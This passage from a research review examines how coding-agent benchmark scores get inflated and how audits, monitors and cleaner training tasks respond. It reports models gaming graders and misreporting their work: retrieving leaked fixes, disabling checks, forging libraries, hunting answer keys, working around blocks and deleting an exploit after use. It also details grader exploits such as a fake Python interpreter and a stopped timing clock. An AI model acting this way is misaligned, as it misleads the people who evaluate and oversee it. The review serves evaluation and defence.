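| Unnamed frontier model | *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | 48.0 | 15.6 | 32% |
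| GPT-5.4 | Gupta and colleagues | 5.3 | 3.3 | 62% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, told to read the history | Gupta and colleagues | 23.1 | 17.1 | 74% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | Gupta and colleagues | 18.1 | 14.4 | 79% |

The last three shares are probably too high, because Gupta and colleagues counted a fix as retrieved only if the agent had opened the exact commit that contained it. They missed other ways of reading the same change. (For Opus 4.6, this count comes to 4.7 points, less than the 6.9 points the model lost.) Still, the pattern makes sense. A strong model can solve many of the tasks without retrieval, so retrieval adds relatively little per task, while a weaker model depends on it. A leak can help weaker models more than strong ones and make the gap between them look smaller than it is. Opus 4.8 Max led Composer 2.5 by 12 points with the routes open and by 19 with them closed.

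Some evaluators handle retrieval by changing grades instead of rerunning tasks. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a rule that bans web access and the usual ways of viewing a project's history. Where a scaffold can't enforce the ban on history, the researchers search the trajectory afterwards and change any pass that broke the ban to a fail. This is simple to apply, but it can badly understate a model's ability. If Cursor had counted every pass with a retrieved fix as a fail, Opus 4.8 Max would have scored 32%, less than half of its score with retrieval blocked.

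Passing again in the closed rerun does not prove that the model worked out the solution, since it may have memorised the fix or the tests may be weak.

### When searching is part of the job

One can reasonably object to calling any of this cheating. Programmers routinely search the web and read a project's history, and an engineer who ignored a published fix and spent a week rediscovering it would be wasting their employer's money. Adams and colleagues say that blocking the web would make the test less like the way people use coding agents. *BeyondSWE* (2026) goes further by introducing a benchmark whose tasks need knowledge from outside the project, so that searching is one of the skills it measures.

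The scores are still misleading, though the objection is right about searching in general. In most real work nobody has published a fix for the bug, so an agent that passes by finding the merged pull request has shown a skill that won't help there. Copying an existing fix into an older version of a program is also a real job, and a benchmark could test it, but people don't read a SWE-bench score as a measure of that. Jain's position seems sensible to me as a rule for evaluators. Open access is fine if the benchmark is meant to test how well agents use their surroundings, but it's a problem when it changes what the score means.

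The date of the information is the most useful way to tell a leak from legitimate research. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, gives rules for judging trajectories. The agent may read a file as it was before the bug was introduced, or compare two old releases to find when the bug appeared. Reading a commit made after the base commit is a leak if that commit fixes the same issue. Under these rules, the commit's date is the strongest single sign of a leak. Matching issue numbers are weaker evidence because a project may use more than one numbering system.

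Gui draws the line in nearly the same place but also considers what the agent was trying to do. He counts it as honest work if an agent happens to come across later commits while routinely browsing the full history. This is fair to the model, but its score is still inflated if it uses what it saw.

Dates don't always show whether something an agent finds is a leak. *Code Isn't Memory* reports five runs in which the agent opened an old commit that had changed one of the same files as the gold patch. The researchers counted these as leaks, although the commits came before the base commit and *FrogNano*'s rules would allow them. Removing those commits would have changed the task. Poolside found a harder case in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that mostly don't come from public bug fixes. An agent that had to reconstruct an image-rendering program found a well-known small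 renderer on its author's website. The renderer had inspired the task but was not its solution. Adams and colleagues point out that relating a new problem to a solved one is an important engineering skill.

Near-identical code can help confirm a suspicion. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) records an agent that read the official solution and submitted an almost line-for-line copy, differing only in details such as comment wording and quotation marks. The similarity alone wouldn't have shown whether the agent had retrieved the solution or remembered it, but the trajectory showed the agent opening the file.

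### What telling the model not to look changes

Many benchmark prompts do not forbid looking up the fix. The general prompt that Gupta and colleagues used on SWE-Bench Pro tells the model to make the smallest changes that satisfy the description but does not specify where they may come from, so a model that copies the fix has arguably followed the prompt.

Poolside added a sentence to its prompts telling the agent not to use online solutions or copy from other parts of the project's history. In early tests on a version of its model especially prone to retrieving solutions, this reduced the behaviour measurably but didn't end it. Adams and colleagues see another benefit, that evaluators can fairly penalise an agent for breaking rules it was given.

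*Shortcutting the Fix* reports a stronger effect. The researchers told three open-weight models to write original solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE. The models copied drastically less from history, the public project and memory, with little effect on their ability to solve problems. The researchers caution that the result may not hold for closed models, and that an instruction can't replace a properly isolated machine.

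*CheatBench* (2026), which tests nine agents on several kinds of cheating, supports that caution. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. A short reminder in the prompt could reduce cheating substantially, but not reliably. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when told to submit its own work. These rates cover much more than retrieved fixes, so they don't show how many SWE-bench passes a reminder would change.

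An instruction not to look up the answer also makes the score depend on obedience. Suppose two models are equally good at fixing bugs and the answer is still within reach. The model that ignores the instruction will score higher. If access to the answer were blocked, the two would score about the same, and their trajectories would still show which of them had tried to look it up.

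## Checking whether the grader can be satisfied without a solution

A model can pass without working out a fix or finding an existing one if it can interfere with the program that grades it. Better tests don't prevent this, so an evaluator has to examine the grader itself.

### What each part of a grader trusts

A grader in the SWE-bench style restores the test files, applies the hidden tests, runs them and reads the output. Each step depends on an assumption that the grader doesn't check. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired all four steps, and many of the faults it found had denied passes to models that weren't cheating.

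Restoring the test files stops a model from passing by rewriting the tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its 2025 evaluation logs and found five models that had edited tests on SWE-bench Verified, each on one to eight of 498 tasks. None of the edits worked, because the grader put the original files back. But the grader can restore only the files it is programmed to restore, and test results also depend on sample data, settings, leftover compiled code and installed programs. The V2 grader now restores sample data as well, with exceptions for six tasks whose gold patches legitimately change it.

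The hidden tests come as a patch, which applies only if the files it edits have the expected contents. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 sometimes updated a sample file that the patch also changed. The patch then wouldn't apply, which caused 44 runs to fail.

The grader's test results are reliable only if the programs and libraries on the machine are genuine. SWE-Bench Pro originally ran the tests in the container where the model had just been working, so the model could have replaced any of those programs or libraries. The V2 team demonstrated this with a scripted agent that got full marks by replacing the program that runs Python with a fake, without changing any of the project's code. An agent can also hurt its own score by accident. In some runs, an agent's routine use of Git left old compiled files behind, and the grader tested those instead of the agent's fix.

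Finally, the grader converts a text log into passes and fails without checking either the log or the conversion. For 47 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the conversion assigned JavaScript tests to the wrong file and dropped failures. The log deserves more suspicion than anything else here, because the submitted code usually runs alongside the program that writes the log.

### Why one flaw can be worth the whole benchmark

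Anyone trying to raise a SWE-bench Verified score without solving the tasks can gain far more from a flaw in the grader than from a weak test. A weak test affects one of the 500 tasks, so exploiting it adds 0.2 percentage points, while exploiting a flaw in the code that grades every task can add up to 100.

KernelBench asks models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips, and rewards kernels that run fast. Its first 100 tasks share one grader. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, explain that this grader measured speed with a clock that the submitted code could alter. A kernel that stopped the clock appeared infinitely fast on every task.

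Graders also become more attractive targets as evaluators close the easier routes. Adams and colleagues saw agents turn to the web after losing access to later history. Some of V2's agents couldn't download a library because the network was blocked, so they forged one on their own machine.

### The Berkeley demonstration

In April 2026 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the doctoral student Hao Wang, published an attack on eight agent benchmarks. Buntz reports in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026) that the group's program solved no tasks but scored 100% on five of the benchmarks, about 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use. The news site Claw Times lists the five as SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench, and the sixth as WebArena,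 a test of web navigation. It adds that the program never called a language model, so the scores can't reflect any ability.

SWE-bench Verified relied on test results that a file in the submitted patch could rewrite, and Terminal-Bench relied on system programs that the agent could replace. *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that WebArena left its reference answers where the agent's browser could open them, and that FieldWorkArena's validation never checked whether an answer was correct.

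hrbrmstr, who writes about security, concludes that benchmark scores measure "well, nothing". This goes too far. The demonstration proves that a program can get a perfect score without ability. It doesn't show that any particular model got its score that way.

### How BenchJack audits a benchmark

The group then automated the search. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, describe BenchJack, a coding agent with instructions for attacking benchmarks. It works in three stages:

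1. It installs the benchmark and maps how the grading works, noting each place where the grader handles something that the model under test could have changed.
2. It searches those places for known kinds of flaw, with help from conventional programs that scan code for risky patterns, and records how serious each flaw is and which tasks it affects.
3. It builds an exploit, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, and keeps revising it to raise the score.

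The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. For example, it can't alter the benchmark before the run starts, which the researchers would count as cheating by the developer. However, BenchJack can read the grader's code while planning the attack, which the model under test normally can't do.

The researchers derived eight classes of flaw from earlier incidents and turned them into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for people who build benchmarks. They then ran BenchJack on ten benchmarks. For each class, the last column of the table lists the benchmarks where that type of flaw was the main way to exploit the grader.

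| Class of flaw | What the design wrongly trusts | Main way into |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | That an agent sharing a machine with the grader leaves the grader alone | SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | That the agent won't come across the reference solution | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| Remote code execution | That submitted material is safe for the grader to run | NetArena, AgentBench |
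| Prompt injection | That text addressed to a language model acting as judge won't sway it | None |
| Weak string matching | That an answer containing the right words is right | WebArena |
| Gaps in evaluation logic | That a property which is easy to check implies the task is done | MLE-Bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | That test results and similar signals are honest | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
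| Excessive permissions | That the agent won't misuse access it doesn't need | None |

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, which mixes different kinds of task. BenchJack scored below 90% there but still passed every task in the database part. OSWorld had been the most resistant benchmark in April, at 73%, but BenchJack got a near-perfect score on it a few weeks later, so a benchmark's resistance to one attack may not mean it will resist another.

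BenchJack reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Isolation failures were fairly few but tended to make every task exploitable. Gaps in evaluation logic were more common and usually needed a separate exploit for each task. The number of known flaws is therefore a poor guide to how far a score could be inflated, and an auditor with limited time should start with the code that all the tasks share.

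### How far automatic patching helped

Wang, Li and colleagues next had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. The repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and its success rate fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro held up better. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks on each of them, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. The researchers attribute this to good design, such as stronger separation between agent and grader and output in a fixed, structured form. They argue that when the agent and grader run in the same process, a code fix can't separate them, so the benchmark needs a redesign.

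The figure of zero for WebArena and OSWorld means that one attacker found no working exploit after three rounds. Claude Code supplied both that attacker and the repairer, and a stronger or different attacker might find one. The loop also stops when no exploit works or when the remaining flaws need a redesign. Neither condition requires the repaired grader to accept correct solutions, so a grader that failed every submission would appear secure.

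Zhong and colleagues ran into this problem. Their repair loop has a hacker that attacks the grader, a fixer that patches it, and a solver that attempts the task honestly to check that the patched grader still accepts honest solutions. On KernelBench they saved money by replacing the solver with one stored reference solution. Before the repairs, attacks by a model stronger than the one in the loop succeeded 76% of the time. Afterwards they never succeeded, but the grader also rejected every honest solution. The repairs had blocked the standard way of loading a custom kernel, which the reference solution didn't use. When the researchers had the fixer relax two of the defences, the grader accepted 98% of the stronger model's honest attempts and still stopped the attacks.

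On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, with a real solver in the loop, successful attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but honest passes also fell, from 76% to 65%. One task was to debug a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer blocked faked results by comparing the program's calculations with a reference, but this check also failed honest solutions that used a slightly different formula.

Other tasks can't be repaired in their present form. One asks the agent to destroy a file by overwriting it several times, but from inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

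### Exploits that models and developers have used

The clearest recent case from the SWE-bench family is the forged libraries in V2. Software projects usually depend on other people's libraries, and the V2 agents couldn't download them because they had no network connection. In three tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash altered the machine's stored libraries or the records used to verify them. Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, forged a library version and a matching record. All these attempts passed in the agent's own container but failed in a clean one, because the patch didn't include the forged files.

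It is hard to tell whether the models were trying to fool the grader, because an engineer without a network connection might also write a stand-in for a missing library to keep working. The pass is false either way, since the patch doesn't work without the stand-in. Three tasks out of 642 account for only about half a percentage point of the score.

CAISI found in its 2025 logs that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed five of the 498 Verified tasks by methods such as disabling a check in the project's code or adding special logic for the tested cases. These were false acceptances rather than forgeries. CAISI found no such passes by the other four models. On CVE-Bench, where an agent must attack a server through one specified security flaw, several models caused the required effect by other means. In one case, GPT-4o was supposed to trap the server in an endless loop with a specially formed request.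 It flooded the server with random data instead, and the grader recorded a success because it checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

Terminal-Bench has had trouble of a different kind, mostly with the people submitting results. In April 2026 Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* listed these cases:

- OB-1, an agent from OpenBlock, ran with altered time limits on the first version of the benchmark. OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was against the rules, and according to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the agent returned to first place after a rerun with the correct limits.
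- OB-1 also carried encrypted solutions inside its own program. The maintainers removed it, and OpenBlock apologised publicly.
- Pilot, from QuantFlow, uploaded each task's tests as part of its set-up. QuantFlow called this an accident. The maintainers removed the entry and invited a new one.
- ForgeCode's agent wrote itself a file of notes at the start of each task, and in several runs the notes included a solution from the internet. The maintainers changed those passes to fails.

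The maintainers distinguish reward hacking from cheating, in which the submitter alters the benchmark or gives the agent information about specific tasks. Nobody in these four cases forged a test result. The leaderboard had depended on submitters running the benchmark as supplied. Repairing the grader can't remove that dependence, because a developer who controls the whole run can get around any defence in the code, as Zhong and colleagues point out. Terminal-Bench's new rules therefore require a trajectory for every pass, which a language model checks for reward hacking. Submitters can dispute its findings.

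In the best-known case of a published claim that relied on an exploited grader, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system in February 2025 that wrote CUDA kernels. The company said these made programs run 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the gains. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then admitted this had let the system avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases.

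*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a flaw that is probably similar. The grader reads a kernel's output from memory that can still hold the correct answer from an earlier calculation, so a kernel that does nothing can appear correct and extremely fast.

### What a constructed exploit says about published scores

A fair objection is that the Berkeley results are weak evidence about the scores companies publish. BenchJack reads the grader's code and its only purpose is to break the grader, whereas a model in an ordinary evaluation sees only the task and has not been asked to cheat.

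Exploits seem harder to find without access to the grader's code. Zhong and colleagues told three leading models to find shortcuts but did not let them see this code. At least one model succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) from five collections of command-line tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the models succeeded on 13 of 89 tasks, whereas BenchJack could exploit nearly all of them. One KernelBench exploit slowed down the reference program that the grader compared the kernel with, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Hackers that could read the grader found this exploit twice, while those without access did not find it in 49 attempts.

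Published scores are also evidence against widespread forgery. A model that had a trick for passing every SWE-bench task, and used it whenever it was stuck, would have scored close to 100%. The best score on Verified in February 2026 was 80.9%, so no leading model can have been doing this routinely. This doesn't rule out a few forged passes, and the argument no longer holds once scores earned without forgery approach 100%, as they now do on V2.

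A model can learn to exploit a flaw in the grader without reading the grader's code. If one of its many attempts in training passes without solving the task, the reward reinforces that behaviour, and the same trick can earn the reward again on other tasks that share the grading code. While searching for high scores, Sakana's system found a flaw that its developers had missed. CAISI warns that evaluators increasingly have to consider models that may have learned reward hacking in training.

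METR's tests of OpenAI's o3 suggest that a habit like this can be strong. Zhong and colleagues cite reward hacking in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and Buntz reports it in every run on certain tasks where models could see the scoring function. SWE-bench normally hides its tests and much of its grading, so these rates probably overstate the risk there.

For SWE-bench scores so far, the objection seems mostly right. CAISI found successful cheating to be relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, and the forgeries in V2 would have moved a score by about half a point. It would be wrong to subtract points from a published score merely because an exploit exists. But CAISI also found that models attempt to cheat much more often than they succeed, so low success rates partly reflect defences such as restoring the test files. The models in its logs date from 2025, and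 its search may have missed cases. Detection may also get harder. Wang, Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Mythos Preview model deleted an exploit after using it.

### The basic checks

The easiest check is to submit an empty patch for every task and confirm that each one fails. If an empty patch passes, either the hidden tests pass without the fix or the grader records a pass by default. On benchmarks that ask for an answer instead of a patch, an evaluator can submit a plainly wrong answer, which would have immediately exposed the flaw in FieldWorkArena's validation.

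The gold patch must then pass every task. A failure points to a broken environment, a faulty reading of the log, or a repair that has made the grader too strict. The 642 tasks in V2 meet both conditions. But SWE-bench also largely meets them by construction, since every task has a fail-to-pass test, and the Berkeley program still scored 100% on Verified. Neither an empty patch nor a gold patch interferes with the grader, so the two checks don't test what happens when a patch does.

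Grading should also be done outside the agent's container. The V2 team saves the agent's changes as a patch, applies it to a fresh copy of the task's image and runs the tests there, so any replaced programs and forged libraries remain in the old container. This also protects honest models. In a separate comparison of scaffolds, the team graded runs in the agent's own container, and 13 failed because the agent had rebuilt part of the project using a different version of Node (the program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used.

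A clean container does not protect against a forgery inside the patch, because the patch is the one thing the grader has to accept. BenchJack's main exploit on SWE-bench Verified was such a forgery. The V2 team therefore also inspects patches for instructions that redirect a library to a copy inside the patch, verification records for libraries that the image doesn't contain, and large new folders that imitate third-party software.

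## Tracing what models learn from benchmark-style graders in training

A leaked fix or a weak test distorts the score when it is in a benchmark, but in a training task it can change the model itself, because the developer ends up rewarding attempts that exploit it. The model may therefore have practised a shortcut many times before anyone tests it on a benchmark where the shortcut works.

### From benchmark to training task

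A SWE-bench task needs only a past fix from a public project and the tests that came with it, and public projects contain enormous numbers of fixes. Researchers have used a similar method to build collections of training tasks, including SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, in which a model earns the reward when its code passes the tests. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang, who built SWE-bench with colleagues, also worked on SWE-smith, and Jain, who wrote Cursor's audit of retrieved fixes, had earlier worked on R2E-Gym.

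Companies do this on a larger scale. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a process that started from about 236,000 commits in public projects and kept 30,000 to 60,000 of them as tasks. Each commit supplies the task description, the starting code and the hidden tests, and its change serves as the gold patch. During reinforcement learning, a passing solution earns a reward of 1, and nothing else earns a positive reward. Small penalties discourage malformed commands, failed tool calls and giving up too early, but the published list includes no penalty for copying a fix.

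Poolside keeps a training task only if the gold patch passes the tests and an empty patch fails them. These checks miss the same faults in training tasks as they do in benchmarks.

Snowflake measured how much training tasks that accept wrong patches can lower a model's score. Its small model scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified after training on the unchanged R2E-Gym tasks, and 65.0% after training on filtered and repaired ones. Many scaffolds also silently repair a model's malformed commands, so an attempt full of errors can still earn the full reward. When Snowflake ran 13 deliberately malformed commands through four public training frameworks, most of the commands executed. Its own training runs kept collapsing as formatting errors built up, until it began checking the model's raw output.

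Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, may be a more serious case. ClawBeat's *Xiaomi's affordable flagship AI leads the open models* (2026) reports that Xiaomi released about 7,000 training tasks with automatic graders alongside its MiMo-V2.6 models, and had built protections against reward hacking into its training. In a post that Gui cites, Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, then reported that two thirds of MiMo v2.6's coding tasks leak the answer. If these are the tasks Xiaomi trained on, the models could still access many answers despite the protections. The share of rewarded attempts that used a leaked answer may differ from two thirds, since a model can solve a task without using the leak.

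*CodeMidas* (Luo, 2026) describes a way to build training tasks without past bug fixes. Coding agents choose a behaviour of an existing program, describe it, and create tests by running the original code. This produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 projects, and training on them improved MiMo-V2.5 on all five benchmarks tested. Because the tasks don't depend on a bug-fix commit, there may be none for a model to find, but an agent with web access could still copy from the original program, which is public.

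### Why the reward favours shortcuts on hard tasks

Suppose that a share s of a model's attempts at a task take a shortcut that always passes, and that the other attempts are honest and pass with probability q. Shortcuts then make up

s / (s + (1 − s) × q)

of the attempts that earn a reward. If 10% of attempts take the shortcut and honest attempts succeed 5% of the time, the rewarded share is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.045), or about 69%. If honest attempts succeed 80% of the time, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.72), or about 12%. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but on the hard task most of what it learns from is the shortcut.

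The effect also compounds. As a crude simplification, suppose the attempts in each round of training have the same mix as the rewarded attempts in the previous round. On the hard task, shortcuts then rise from 10% of attempts to 69% after one round and 98% after two. On the easy task, they take ten rounds to pass half. Real training changes a model far more gradually, but it also shifts the model toward shortcuts.

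Common training methods strengthen this push. Poolside compares each attempt's reward with the average reward of the other attempts at the same task. On the hard task the average is 0.145, so a successful shortcut scores 0.855 above average. On the easy task the average is 0.82, so the same shortcut scores only 0.18 above average. Poolside also samples tasks in proportion to how often the model fails them, so the hard task comes up nearly five times as often. Together, these effects make the hard task push the model towards the shortcut about 23 times as strongly as the easy one does.

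On the hard task, honest attempts earn 0.05 on average, below the group average of 0.145, so training makes the typical honest attempt less likely.

Filters meant to remove useless tasks can make training worse by favouring tasks with leaked solutions. Poolside drops tasks that the starting model never solves, since they give it nothing to learn from. If a task's tests require a function name that nobody could guess, every attempt fails without a leak, and the filter removes the task. If the fix has leaked, one attempt in ten may find it. The task then looks hard but solvable and worth extra practice, even though the model is rewarded only for taking a shortcut.

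In the example, the shortcut always works and the model uses it equally often on easy and hard tasks. Neither is likely to be exactly true in practice. A model can usually detect when it is stuck, so training can teach it to use the shortcut only then. We should expect models trained on leaky tasks to look for leaked answers mostly when a task is hard.

### Two training runs

In 2026, a reinforcement learning run for Poolside's Laguna M.1 model gained about 20 points on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend. It reached about 64%, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Adams and colleagues became suspicious because the model hadn't improved similarly on other benchmarks. They found it was reading the fix from later repository history left in the benchmark's containers.

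The leak was already in the containers before the score jumped that weekend, so it can't explain the jump. Something in training must have made the model start using the leak, or use it far more often. Poolside doesn't say whether its training tasks leaked as well. The model could have learned to use the leak directly if they did; otherwise, training may just have made it explore more, which then raised its benchmark score. The released version of Laguna M.1 scores 49.2% on repaired containers, and Poolside found no significant reward hacking in those runs.

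*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, has better evidence because it compares two training runs. The team builds its tasks from pull requests, as SWE-bench does. It removed later commits from the training tasks and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. It then used an automated reviewer to check attempts by Qwen-Turbo, one of its models, for suspicious behaviour.

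| Behaviour during training | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Mining the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the grading code | 8.3% | 41.5% |

The team concludes that cleaning the tasks removed the advantage of the older shortcuts, while fetching the solution still helped models pass. This is probably right, but the pass rates aren't enough to prove it. If models turn to shortcuts when they are stuck, those attempts come disproportionately from hard tasks and would pass less often anyway, so a shortcut could help a lot and still show a below-average pass rate. For the same reason, the 72.3% pass rate for retrieved solutions probably understates how much they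 help.

More than a fifth of the attempts still searched the commit history after the team had removed the later commits. Some of this is surely ordinary work, since engineers read old commits to understand code. But the result suggests that cleaning up a training task doesn't quickly end the behaviour.

The Qwen team then trained the model with a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, network use and opened files, and cuts the reward when it detects a shortcut. Between rounds of training, a coding agent reviews a sample of attempts for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list. The team compared this model with one trained without the monitor. In the table, a clean pass is one in which the monitor found no shortcut.

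| Benchmark | All passes, no monitor | All passes, with monitor | Clean passes, no monitor | Clean passes, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |

The model trained without the monitor has higher ordinary scores on all three benchmarks, with a 12-point lead on Verified, but it is far behind on clean passes. The training curves show that late in its run, the pass rate stayed high while clean passes fell sharply, so shortcuts were replacing legitimate solutions the model had been able to produce earlier.

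The same monitor both shaped the training and measured the result, so the second model might only have learned to hide its shortcuts. In that case, though, it should have kept passing just as often, and its ordinary pass rate fell by about 8 points on average. It seems to have given up some passes that it could get only by cheating.

The Qwen team argues from such results that no fixed reward can stay effective as a model improves, and that developers must keep rebuilding their graders. It found a similar problem with web pages, where no test suite can judge the design. When language models graded the pages from code and screenshots, longer code could get higher scores, so the model in training wrote longer and longer code. A grader that clicked through the finished page didn't have this weakness. These experiments make the claim plausible, but they cover one company's models and a few kinds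 of reward, which is a narrow basis for a claim about every fixed reward. It is also hard to block every exploit. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) recounts a case in which the Qwen team blocked certain actions on GitHub and its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

If training builds a habit, the habit should persist where it no longer helps. Gui's study is the most direct test of this so far. Nearly every model looked for a fix that he had removed. He ran nine models three times on each of 20 tasks, for 540 runs in total. The tasks came from a private training pipeline and don't appear in the public benchmarks. Every model had the same tools and prompt, which gave it the role of a coding agent and encouraged it to reason step by step.

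In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to fix a timing bug in the Linux kernel's networking code. It looked for another copy of the kernel source on the machine, then considered whether the project's copy contained later commits. It wrote in its reasoning that benchmarks often copy a project at the base commit and may leave the fix in the copy. It then widened the search, checking Git's storage for leftover data, trying the network and looking for cached packages on the disk. It found nothing and went back to the task.

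The tasks from the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM give a cleaner comparison between models than the Linux ones, because kernel work gives a model ordinary reasons to inspect the machine's installed files. Gui also treats one FFmpeg task, a fault in the build system, as a legitimate reason to inspect installed packages. The counts for the other nine tasks are:

| Model | Tasks with any flagged search | Tasks with a search of Git history or the network |
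|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8 | 7 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 8 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 3 | 3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3 | 2 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Flash | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 |

A task counts if the model searched in any of its three runs, so these are not rates per run, but the models still clearly differ. MiMo searched much less than the MiniMax models, despite the leak that Vals AI reported. If leaky training tasks were the main cause, one might expect MiMo to be near the top. This is weak evidence either way, because nobody outside the companies knows how badly the other models' training tasks leaked.

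Gui reports that more models searched on harder tasks, as expected from the reward arithmetic. He measures difficulty by how much a task's reward varies between attempts. This variation is largest for tasks that models solve about half the time, so "hard" here means unpredictable. The two tasks on which no model searched were correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding one piece of information to FFmpeg's description of an image format. Both are so small that looking for the published fix would save little work.

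### Learned habit or general resourcefulness

Gui argues that the searching is "a *learned shortcut*" that models picked up in training environments that leak the answer. He infers this from how finished models behave, as he didn't observe any training. At least two other explanations fit much of what he saw.

The models may simply be resourceful. An agent that is good at finding information will look for the answer when it gets stuck, even if nobody rewarded it for finding a leaked fix. It would also search more on hard tasks, so the difficulty pattern fits both explanations. Evidence from outside coding supports this one. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research test, and went looking for the answer key. MIRI counts two successful attempts and sixteen failures. Practice on leaked bug fixes probably didn't teach the model to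 do something that elaborate, though other training might have encouraged it.

Alternatively, the models may not have known that searching wasn't allowed, since Gui's prompt, as he describes it, didn't forbid it. But Poolside and *Shortcutting the Fix* tried clear bans, which reduced copying without ending it, so unclear instructions are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 make all three explanations harder to judge. Gui saw nothing suspicious in any of its runs except on the build-system task, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem people had reported. But Cursor's audit found that the same model retrieved fixes in most of its successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro. The blocked network alone doesn't explain the difference, because Gui also counted failed attempts to reach the web, and Opus made none.

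Several differences between the studies could matter. Cursor's agent had to produce a patch that would pass tests, while Gui's models could only read the code and propose a plan, which may have put less pressure on them to be right. Cursor also ran Opus at its highest effort setting. Opus may also have remembered some of the fixes in Gui's tasks, which come from three very well-known projects, and Gui counts recall as honest work. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports that the security company Endor Labs found both leaked files and remembered patches when it tested Opus 4.8 and two other models on security tasks.

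Opus 4.6's behaviour varies just as widely. It gained very different amounts from leaks in Cursor's set-up and in that of Gupta and colleagues. MIRI reports that METR saw it try to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at an early version of the MirrorCode tasks. The habit depends too much on the setting to be automatic, so if training did instil it, the models also learned when to use it. A clean record in one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in the next.

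Experiments that deliberately train models on exploitable graders show that Gui's mechanism can work. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on various coding tasks with such graders. Both models reliably learned to exploit the graders and continued to do so in new environments with a different structure. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. The models sought reward less before this training, so the training must have caused at least part of the change.

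Models don't always learn reward hacking so easily. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The research group found it harder than expected to get models to learn reward hacking on these problems through reinforcement learning. It suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalise the behaviour from one problem to another. When the group instead trained models on examples of hacking, the GPT-OSS family generalised much more readily. Gui's models come from six companies, so this explanation may apply to only some of them.

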